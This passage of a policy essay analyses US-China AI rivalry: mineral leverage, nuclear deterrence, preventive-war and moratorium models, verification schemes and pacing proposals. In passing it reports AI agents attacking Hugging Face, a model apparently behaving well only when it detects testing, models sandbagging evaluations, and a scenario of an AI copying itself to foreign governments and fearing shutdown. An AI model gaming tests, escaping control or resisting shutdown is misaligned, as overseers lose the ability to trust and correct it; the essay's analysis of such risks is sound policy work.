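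A port that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't face this risk. That gives foreign ports and shipping companies a reason to choose Chinese models even if American ones are several months ahead. They would still depend on the developer for new versions and have to trust that the model had no hidden flaws.

### Rare earths as a counterweight

China's control of mineral supplies may be its best response to an American lead in software. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are used in the powerful magnets in electric motors. In 2024, China accounted for 60% of the world's rare-earth mining and 91% of its refining (Fitzgerald, 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). It also produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, which must be refined before chipmakers can use it.

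China has already used its mineral exports as leverage. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for tighter US controls on chip exports. It restricted exports of some rare earths in April 2025 and many more that October. The controls helped force Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

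Under the truce that followed, China suspended the mineral ban and the October controls. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions, but only until January. The United States has also suspended its measures against China's maritime industry.

Each country had a different kind of leverage at the September summit in Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump claimed America led in AI "by at least a year", while his officials were still asking China to restore rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels". In November Beijing threatened countermeasures against the new American limits on renting AI chips abroad.

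A ban on mineral exports does its damage slowly. A motor factory with three months' supply of magnets wouldn't stop until three months after the ban, and some metal would still arrive through other countries. China therefore can't use a ban to stop a cyberattack that is already under way, but it can make the following years expensive for the attacker, because even a country with much better AI would need years to build refineries. A ban also encourages buyers to open mines and refineries elsewhere, which weakens the threat of another ban.

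## Risks to military systems and nuclear deterrence

A state that fears its rival's AI could respond with a nuclear attack, which is faster than a ban on mineral exports. The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities with nuclear missiles in about half an hour, and each expects the other to retaliate if attacked. AI would upset this balance if it let one side attack safely, and could upset it if one side merely believed that the other would soon be able to.

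### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) credits this ability with helping to keep the Cold War superpowers out of total war, because whichever struck first could expect to be destroyed in return. Countries protect it by hiding some of their weapons, carrying missiles through deep water on submarines and around the countryside on lorries. China has several hundred warheads and the United States several thousand, so China has more to fear from an attack that destroys nearly all of a country's arsenal.

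AI might find hidden nuclear weapons by combining faint clues from sonar, satellite images and intercepted radio signals faster than any team of analysts. If an attacker destroyed most of those weapons first, its missile defences would have to stop only the few missiles that survived. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI to improve sensors and targeting, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he concludes that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". An attacker might also block the order to retaliate. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers a possible "wonder weapon" that gets past cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems.

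In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not make a reliable disarming strike possible against a well-prepared country. The defender can build decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its command computers off outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. Some defences are very simple. For example, Britain's prime minister gives each missile submarine a handwritten letter with instructions in case the government has been destroyed, and no hacker can alter it.

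Finding a weapon is also not enough to destroy it. Suppose a satellite spots a lorry carrying a missile, and the attacker's own missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. At 50 kilometres an hour, the lorry could be anywhere within 25 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. The attacker would have to track it continuously, even through cloud and tunnels, or fire from much closer.

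An attacker would have to do this for every weapon at once. The table uses invented numbers for a country with 100 mobile launchers, each carrying one warhead.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of stopping each missile that survives | Chance that at least one warhead gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | No missile defence | 99% |
| 95% | 90% | 39% |
| 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 80%, because of decoys | 90% | 87% |

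Even the attacker in the third row, whose weapons work extraordinarily well, has a one in ten chance of losing a city. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but a single flaw in the attacker's AI could make it miss dozens of launchers. Fearon points out that nobody can test such an attack under real conditions. An attacker would therefore have to risk its cities on estimated success rates.

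The argument is weaker if the lead grows faster than the defender can respond. A country might need years to build more submarines, though it could build decoy lorries in months. Rendall and colleagues also cite a warning that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reason for humility, but not for thinking that a disarming strike would succeed. Fearon's argument is the better one for any AI whose abilities we can describe.

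He concludes that even a country with a huge economic and military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or turn members of a society against one another.

But a government may not accept Fearon's argument. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in another chapter of the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do, whether or not they are right. A government that feared a disarming strike might build more warheads. It might also prepare to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors reported an attack, before enemy missiles landed, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

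### Command, bad data and supplies

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided it was a false alarm, partly because the system showed only five missiles and a real attack would have involved many more. To make that decision, he needed time to think and enough confidence to distrust the system.

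AI could reduce both. Suppose, hypothetically, that a warning system examines 1,000 suspicious sensor readings a year and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack, so it raises a false alarm about once every ten years. If the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 each year, about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. A system that is right 9,999 times out of 10,000 could therefore still mislead an officer.

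Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time in a crisis. Several countries have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but they doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise. They cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch. Automation may appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground, because it makes retaliation seem certain even if an attack kills the state's leaders.

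AI advice has other weaknesses. Rendall and colleagues cite Kenneth Payne, who studies AI and strategy and thinks that an AI built to assume everyone acts rationally might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy might also manipulate the AI with misleading inputs. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, warns that a rare false statement by an AI could lead to escalation if officials trusted it and based further decisions on it.

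#### Hackers in military networks

An intruder could alter the data that officers and their AI systems rely on. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

A country that finds hackers in its missile-warning network may not be able to tell whether they are only reading messages or preparing to switch the network off. In peacetime it can investigate for weeks, but in a crisis it might assume that a nuclear attack was about to begin.

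Military supplies are easier to disrupt than nuclear command because armed forces order them from thousands of companies and move much of their equipment through commercial ports. Hackers who disrupted those ports could delay tanks as well as commercial cargo. False stock records could also delay repairs at a military depot. If 5% of the records are wrong and a repair needs ten different parts, all ten will be where the records place them only about 60% of the time, so about four repairs in ten will be held up. Once staff discover the errors, they have to check every record.

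#### What the armed forces are doing with AI

Both countries want to use AI to act faster. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China's army has tried to use it to gain an advantage by making military decisions faster than its enemies. On 30 September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

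Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in the American armed forces and to protect skills that soldiers might lose as AI takes over tasks. Congress has not passed either.

These plans show what the armed forces want more clearly than they show how much commanders already rely on AI. Liao fears that under wartime pressure commanders will come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless clear rules specify which decisions humans must make. He expects fatal mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". But he says researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

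### When a weakening state would rather fight now

A preventive attack is one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. It makes sense to the attacker if fighting now has a better expected result than waiting.

Suppose a hypothetical state, Norland, trails its rival Sudland in AI. Norland values its present independence at 100 points and life under Sudland's domination at zero. It estimates that attacking Sudland's data centres would be worth 40 points on average, after allowing for failure, retaliation and the chance of nuclear war. If q is the chance that Sudland will come to dominate Norland, waiting is worth 100 × (1 − q) points. Norland therefore prefers to attack once q exceeds 60%.

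Sudland could promise never to use its advantage, which would be better for both states than war. But once it was dominant, nothing would force it to keep the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might eventually help states make binding promises, but it would have to do so before Norland lost patience.

#### How secrecy makes it worse

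Suppose Sudland has either a small lead, which gives it a 20% chance of dominating Norland, or a large one, which gives it an 80% chance. If Norland knows the size of the lead, it attacks only when the lead is large.

If Sudland hides its progress and Norland thinks there is a 70% chance that Sudland's lead is large, Norland puts its overall chance of being dominated at 62% (70% of 80%, plus 30% of 20%). It therefore attacks even if the lead is actually small, in which case Sudland has provoked a war by hiding its weakness.

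Secrecy can also prevent an attack. If Norland thought Sudland's lead was equally likely to be small or large, its estimate would be 50% and it would hold back even if the lead was large. A leader with a large advantage therefore has a reason to hide it, but hiding it works only while its rival isn't suspicious.

Norland also has to guess when Sudland will become unstoppable. If it knew this would happen in exactly two years, it could use most of that time to negotiate, spy and improve its own AI. But if there is a 5% chance each month that Norland loses its last opportunity to act, and it spends a year gathering better intelligence, it has a 46% chance of waiting too long.

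#### Would China or the United States do it?

For real nuclear powers, an attack would probably be worth far less than 40 points. If it were worth five points, Norland would have to be more than 95% sure of losing its independence before it attacked.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's AI programme. It is also hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, such as running computers in a data centre.

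But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. In a letter quoted by the Lowy Institute, Dan Wang objects that nobody can seize a chip factory by force, and that Beijing wanted Taiwan for decades before anyone was talking about AI. He is probably right about China's motives, but a state that was losing the race might gain enough by stopping the factories from supplying its rival, without capturing them.

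### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that the threat of sabotage can keep the peace. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project. Since every state knows this, none has much to gain from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

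*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a state's possible responses to a rival's AI project, in order of escalation. The state would begin by spying on the project. It might then secretly interfere with a training run, for instance by introducing small errors that make the model worse. If that failed, it could openly attack the power or cooling systems of data centres, and finally bomb the data centres.

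#### Could a state hide its project?

The threat of sabotage can deter a project only if rivals can find it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect spies to find such projects because frontier AI needs huge data centres and large staffs. American developers' weak security and the number of employees willing to talk to journalists support this view.

Finding a data centre is much easier than knowing what happens inside it. The same chips can serve customers one day and run automated AI research the next. OpenAI took about a week to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a foreign intelligence service could easily miss the start of recursive self-improvement. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably never be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

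#### What would count as a bid for dominance?

The RAND essay also objects that AI progress has no obvious threshold at which to attack. In a nuclear crisis, by contrast, both sides know what a launch is. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to tell one another which AI projects they would treat as a threat and which they would accept. They are most concerned about AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement.

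Developers are handing their research to AI gradually, so a rival has no obvious point at which to attack. If AI did a quarter of a company's research last year and does half this year, the rival has to decide whether to attack when that share is 50%, 80% or 99%. An early attack may start a war over an ordinary product, while a late one may fail.

#### Could sabotage stay limited?

According to the RAND essay, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A threat to do so is therefore not credible and would probably not stop either side from developing AI. To address the danger of escalation, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose starting with milder and more secret measures. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

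Milder measures are more believable but may achieve less. Tim Genewein estimates that training algorithms become three to six times as efficient each year. At that rate, if an attack destroyed 80% of a country's AI chips, the remaining 20% could do as much training as the full stock once did within 11 to 18 months, without any new chips. The attacker would take an enormous risk to gain about a year. That year might matter if the two sides used it to reach an agreement, but the country that was attacked might not want one.

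*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI resilient enough to survive an attack. If Sudland protected its data centres so well that attacking them was worth only 20 points to Norland, Norland would attack only if it were more than 80% sure that it would otherwise lose its independence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the opposite, because their deterrent works only if each side can still disable the other's projects. Protection makes an attack less tempting, but it would also let a country pursue dominance more safely.

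Mueller adds that a victim may not know who carried out a secret attack, which weakens threats of punishment. He thinks states should also consider rewarding restraint, for example by sharing technology or information. Rewards don't require anyone to identify a saboteur.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, while neither side knows how far the other has got. She draws on the security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself frightens another into arming as well. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions between 1945 and 1962, and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, moving quickly and openly to AGI would shorten the dangerous period.

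She also thinks that AGI could help to prevent wars once it existed. Before blockading a port, a government could use AGI to estimate how the other side would interpret the blockade, how it would affect trade and whether allies would join in. Rival governments could each build their own system and agree on common methods for testing the systems and presenting their forecasts. If both systems predicted that a blockade would probably lead to war, both governments would have a reason to look for an alternative.

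This could work for misunderstandings, but some states know exactly what their rivals want and fight anyway. In the example above, correctly predicting what Sudland would do with its lead could make Norland more likely to attack.

Kreps's case also depends on governments and competing companies being open enough to follow one another's progress, for instance through published test results and estimates of computing power. She acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage by disclosing more than its rival. A fast race makes companies and governments more secretive, so it may remove this openness. She also expected AGI in 15 to 30 years, which would leave much more time to agree on common methods than the companies now expect to have.

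Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, takes the opposite view in the same collection. He thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads developers to neglect safety and security. He observes that companies had sometimes held models back for many months, but by 2025 they described outside testing that lasted days or weeks. In his view, better procedures explain part of the change, but companies were still releasing models with faults they could have found.

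Rendall and colleagues' view is closer to Brundage's. They argue that a country that races could lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI it builds. Every arms race carries the first two risks, but the third is new because earlier weapons, such as missiles, had no goals of their own. A country that built superintelligence first would gain nothing if the system escaped human control.

Loss of control would also make a military crisis harder to manage. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible security dilemma between humans and AI, in which people fear that an AI will seize power and the AI expects them to shut it down. Each might have a reason to act first, even if both would rather cooperate. They also cite a scenario in which an AI sends copies of itself, with instructions and a promise of world domination, to foreign governments that have little to lose. A country that had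 stayed out of the race could suddenly become a threat, and other countries might not know why.

How likely this is remains disputed. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Such surveys measure opinion about something nobody has seen. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 make the concern harder to dismiss, but they fall far short of an AI taking over an army.

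The three risks also make one another worse. A government is more likely to let its developers skip safety tests if it fears defeat, and to let AI control its weapons if it fears an imminent attack. Kreps is right that uncertainty is dangerous, but a slower, more open race would also reduce that uncertainty.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in November

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he presented the agreement as one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

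China's account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It does not mention military decisions, and it presents human control as Xi's proposal rather than an agreement between the two presidents.

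The accounts are compatible, since AI that is always under human control could hardly start a war on its own. Xi had used almost the same words about human control at the Shanghai conference in July, so the Chinese account records no new commitment. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement. The public record doesn't show whether Bessent described a real understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish or turned a general remark into a more specific promise.

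Even Bessent's version is unclear about which decisions must involve a human. He first spoke of "any" military decision, but later in the interview said only that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human involved. A defence system that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would violate the first statement but perhaps not the second. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither country has explained how the understanding will work.

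Requiring a human to be "involved" is also a low standard. Suppose an AI proposes 400 targets during an eight-hour shift and one officer has to approve each of them. The officer has 72 seconds per target, which is seldom enough to check the evidence, so the AI would in effect choose the targets even though a human was involved in every decision.

Competition is the main reason either side would break the understanding, although Bessent told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition". If one army's AI can choose and attack a target in ten seconds, an enemy that waits 72 seconds for an officer's approval may lose the weapon it was about to fire.

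## Agreements that would let rivals check each other

Neither Washington nor Beijing can easily check whether the other is keeping their November understanding on military AI. An agreement to slow AI development would also be hard to check. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no company could be confident the others would pause too.

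Each side would slow down or disclose more only if it could see the other doing the same. But an inspection thorough enough to confirm this might also reveal how the inspected side trains its models, which is part of what gives a developer its lead.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem after agreeing in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and checked large loads leaving its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could recognise a forbidden missile largely by its size, without studying how the factory made it. AI is harder to inspect this way because a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model.

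### What inspectors could look at

| What they observe | How they could check it | What a rival might learn | How a cheat might evade the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Register each chip at the factory, then count chips in data centres | How much computing power the other side has | Smuggle chips or make them in an undeclared factory |
| Electricity | Compare meter readings and satellite heat images with declared use | Where the big data centres are | Spread the work over many small sites |
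| Training runs | Examine records and repeat random parts of a run | The training method, unless the equipment hides it | Leave a run out of the records |
| Test results | Put secret questions to the model | How capable the model is | Submit a weaker model, or train the model to fail |
| Incidents | Interview staff and compare the developer's records with victims' reports | Which safeguards failed | Never record the incident |

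Chips are the natural place to start because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. But official records can be far wrong about where chips end up. Prosecutors say smugglers diverted $2.5 billion of servers to China. An agreement would also have to cover China's own chip factories, which Beijing is expanding as fast as it can.

Electricity use can reveal a large undeclared site. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 100,000 of them use 150 megawatts, which is difficult to hide. The same chips spread over 50 sites would use three megawatts at each, and every site could pass for an ordinary data centre. If Chinese engineers can train large models across distant sites as efficiently as they say, a party breaking the agreement might not need to keep its chips in one place.

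Inspectors could check how declared chips are used by comparing the work the chips could have done with the work in the operator's records. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the records show 5 million for permitted training and 1.5 million for customers, 700,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for. That is enough to run about 970 chips on other work all month, though some chips may have been idle or broken.

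Inspectors would also need to know that the recorded training happened. During training, the developer could regularly save a copy of the model's weights and give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that doesn't reveal the weights but would no longer match them if anyone altered them. The inspectors would later pick two consecutive copies at random and use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody had altered them. A sealed computer in the developer's building would then repeat the training between the two copies and report only whether the result matched the second.

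This could keep the method secret, but both sides would have to trust the sealed computer, and one of them would probably have made its parts. It would also miss anything run on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

How often inspectors visit matters too. If they check a random tenth of declared data centres each month, a six-month secret run at one of them has a 47% chance of receiving a visit. If they check a third, the chance is 91%.

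Testing the finished model avoids most questions about how the developer trained it. But the model may deliberately perform badly, or behave well only because it has detected the test, as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash often seemed to do. Incidents are even harder to check, because a developer that reports none may have had none, hidden them or failed to notice them. OpenAI, for example, at first failed to notice the Hugging Face attack.

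### When would a moratorium serve a state's own interest?

Better inspection helps only if states want to keep the agreement. Critics of a moratorium argue that each state would do better by racing, whatever the other did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines this claim with a model of two states that could build superintelligence.

Each state chooses either to pause, which makes its AI completely safe, or to race. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI. The payoffs are:

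- 1 for winning safely
- 1 − W if the other state wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1
- −C for both states if the winner loses control

In this model, the harm from losing control, C, can be greater than 1, which means a disaster can be much worse than victory by a bitter enemy. In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster could be at most as bad as such a victory.

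Suppose the two states are equally capable and W is 1, so the loser gets nothing. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance is 1/(1 + e^(−0.15/σ)), where 0.15 is the safety it has given up and σ measures how uncertain the race is. When σ is 0.1, that chance is 82%.

If C is 4, a state that races against a pausing rival has an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 4), or about 0.20. Its other payoffs are calculated the same way.

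| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| **State races** | 0.20 | −0.18 |

Each state does best by copying the other, so they could settle into pausing together or racing together. Both would prefer to pause together.

The general condition for pausing alongside a rival that also pauses is

C > (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

where q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. In this example q is 0.5, and C has to exceed 1.59. Below that level, both states race. Above 8.86, each would pause even if the other raced. In between, what a state does depends on what it expects of its rival.

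A government that worries less about losing control needs much better evidence from inspectors before it pauses. With these payoffs and a C of 4, a state should pause when it sees at least a 31% chance that its rival will pause too. If C is 2, the chance must be at least 79%.

A gap between the states makes agreement harder. Suppose the leader is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. If C exceeds 1.35, the leader will pause whatever its rival does, but the follower will race to overtake it unless C exceeds 3.56.

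Even when both states "pause" in these formulas, one of them still wins the full prize, so the model compares a reckless race with a slow and perfectly safe one. It doesn't show that a lasting ban on superintelligence would serve either state. Testing that would require replacing the 0.50 with the value of carrying on without superintelligence, which the model doesn't include.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also argues that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. It cites opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park and Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump has since revoked that order, so official concern can also fall. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Its result is still a useful correction to the claim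 that racing is always rational.

### Companies' proposals to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, but the letter did not define how pacing would work, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

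#### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei (2026) made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. He thinks researchers can learn this from today's models, so an extra year or two for research could greatly reduce the danger. In September, he feared that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

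His plan begins with independent evaluators who work inside each company, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks, and have much the same access as its employees. They would report incidents, check that the company was keeping its safety commitments and examine how it trained its models. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with China.

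Only the evaluators have got beyond the proposal stage. Anthropic committed to working with them in September and had begun by the end of November, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. No law requires either company to keep its commitment. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reports that the evaluators are not getting the full access an employee has, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. If American companies are this cautious with evaluators they chose themselves, they would be far more cautious with inspectors who answered to Beijing.

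#### A waiting period for new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law to support his plan. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and set safety thresholds that companies must meet before making their models more capable. It might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The law would let the government block models it considered unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

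None of this is law, but Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the waiting period. It waits 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic can drop both measures at any time. In its share prospectus, it told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

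US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a ban or a full pause because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

#### OpenAI's common limits

Jakub Pachocki's essay on perplexity also proposed that all developers agree to a limit on capability, measured partly by perplexity. They would not exceed it until researchers had reached a specific safety milestone, such as developing a replacement for monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Developers could then agree on the next limit. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it would begin, according to do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Sam Altman endorsed the idea, but no developer is bound by it.

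Comments on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) raised several difficulties besides that of comparing models that divide text into tokens differently. Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could worsen its perplexity score while hardly reducing the abilities it cared about. A limit on pretraining would also not cover reinforcement learning. A company that stopped at the limit could keep improving its methods, then leap ahead when the limit ended. If China stole those methods in the meantime, the slowdown could end for everyone.

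Stein-Perlman would rather limit computing power. Inspectors could check such a limit more easily because they can count chips, but the same limit would allow more capable models as training methods improved. Genewein estimates that after a year, a developer under a fixed limit could train a model that would previously have needed three to six times as much computing power. This is why a METR employee quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks perplexity is a better basis for pacing than computing power alone. An agreement could use both, limiting chips to make cheating visible and testing capability to show when the limits needed tightening.

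### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Neither government announced a penalty for breaking these political commitments. It is unclear whether the dialogue met on time or whether either government has used the channel.

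The channel could be valuable even without inspections. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese company, Washington could tell Beijing that the attack was an accident and explain how to stop it. But Washington could do this only if the developer had noticed the problem and reported it to the government.

Trump did not want much more openness than this. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters at the end of the summit, CBS News reported. His argument is reasonable for training methods, since the leader would give away more than it received, but letting inspectors count chips would not teach China how to train a better model. The moratorium model also suggests that a leader has more reason to pause than a follower does.

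Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China said both sides promised more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The summit produced no known limit on what either country could build, apart from the vague understanding on military decisions. The US had tightened its chip controls days earlier. In the interview where he described the military understanding, Bessent also said the US would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

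In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI with developing countries. The proposal did not give it the power to inspect frontier developers or limit what they train, though such a body might one day employ inspectors.

### Objections to an agreement

#### The two sides are unequal

A follower may reject an agreement that keeps it in second place, while a leader may reject one that lets the follower catch up. A ceiling on capability would stop the leader first and let the follower catch up, while limiting both to the same rate of progress would preserve the gap. China, as the follower, would therefore have reason to prefer a ceiling, and the United States a limit on the rate of progress.

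The best reply to American fears is that the United States could slow down somewhat without any agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers closely. Besides distilling American models, Chinese companies copy proven methods and buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new. If American companies delayed each model's release by another six months, Chinese companies would wait longer for some of this help.

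The argument is stronger for delaying releases than for slowing development, which ChinaTalk expects would shrink the US lead. Evidence on how much distillation helps is scarce, and American companies are already making distillation harder. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the safeguards keep working, delaying releases would hurt Chinese developers less, although they would probably fall further behind anyway.

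#### Neither side trusts the other

Beijing has reason to suspect American motives. Amodei, for example, wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to use safety agreements, as well as export controls, to limit their progress.

Countries can keep an agreement without trusting each other if they can detect cheating before the cheater gains much. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm caught after a month of secret racing gains a lead of only about two weeks. The two governments could begin with checks on chips and incidents, which reveal few valuable methods, and test more intrusive inspections on older models. Such an agreement would not satisfy a government that thinks a two-week lead could be decisive, but neither the United States nor China has shown that it would be.

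#### American competition law may forbid it

An agreement between companies to pause AI development could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead points out that features such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause effective but also help prove that the companies made an agreement.

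Safety may not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. When engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the US Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A company that lost an antitrust case could have to pay three times the damage it had caused.

Companies could reduce the risk by signing separate contracts with the same auditor, though a court might still treat the contracts as one agreement. An earlier Lawfare article proposed that the authorities publish guidance saying they would weigh the benefits of good-faith safety cooperation before condemning it. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require a pause once models cross a defined threshold, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The Democrats' victories in November's midterm elections make AI legislation more likely, but Trump still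 opposes broad limits.

#### Leading companies may want to hold back competitors

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, argues in a reaction reprinted by Freedom Bunker that rules only companies with large legal teams can follow would let those companies shut others out. He adds that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would have the power to stop AI development.

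Amodei's best answer to Karpf is that he is asking for a law, and that he also wants states to be free to pass stricter ones and AI companies to be liable for the harm they cause. A company seeking only protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for either. The waiting period would also mainly affect companies with the most powerful models, since a startup that is years behind has no such model to hold back.

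Le Pogam's complaint about officials is harder to answer. It applies fully to a regulator that can block a model, but much less to one that only collects reports and counts chips. Congress could reduce both dangers by writing the thresholds into law after hearing from smaller developers, and by letting companies challenge the regulator's decisions in court.
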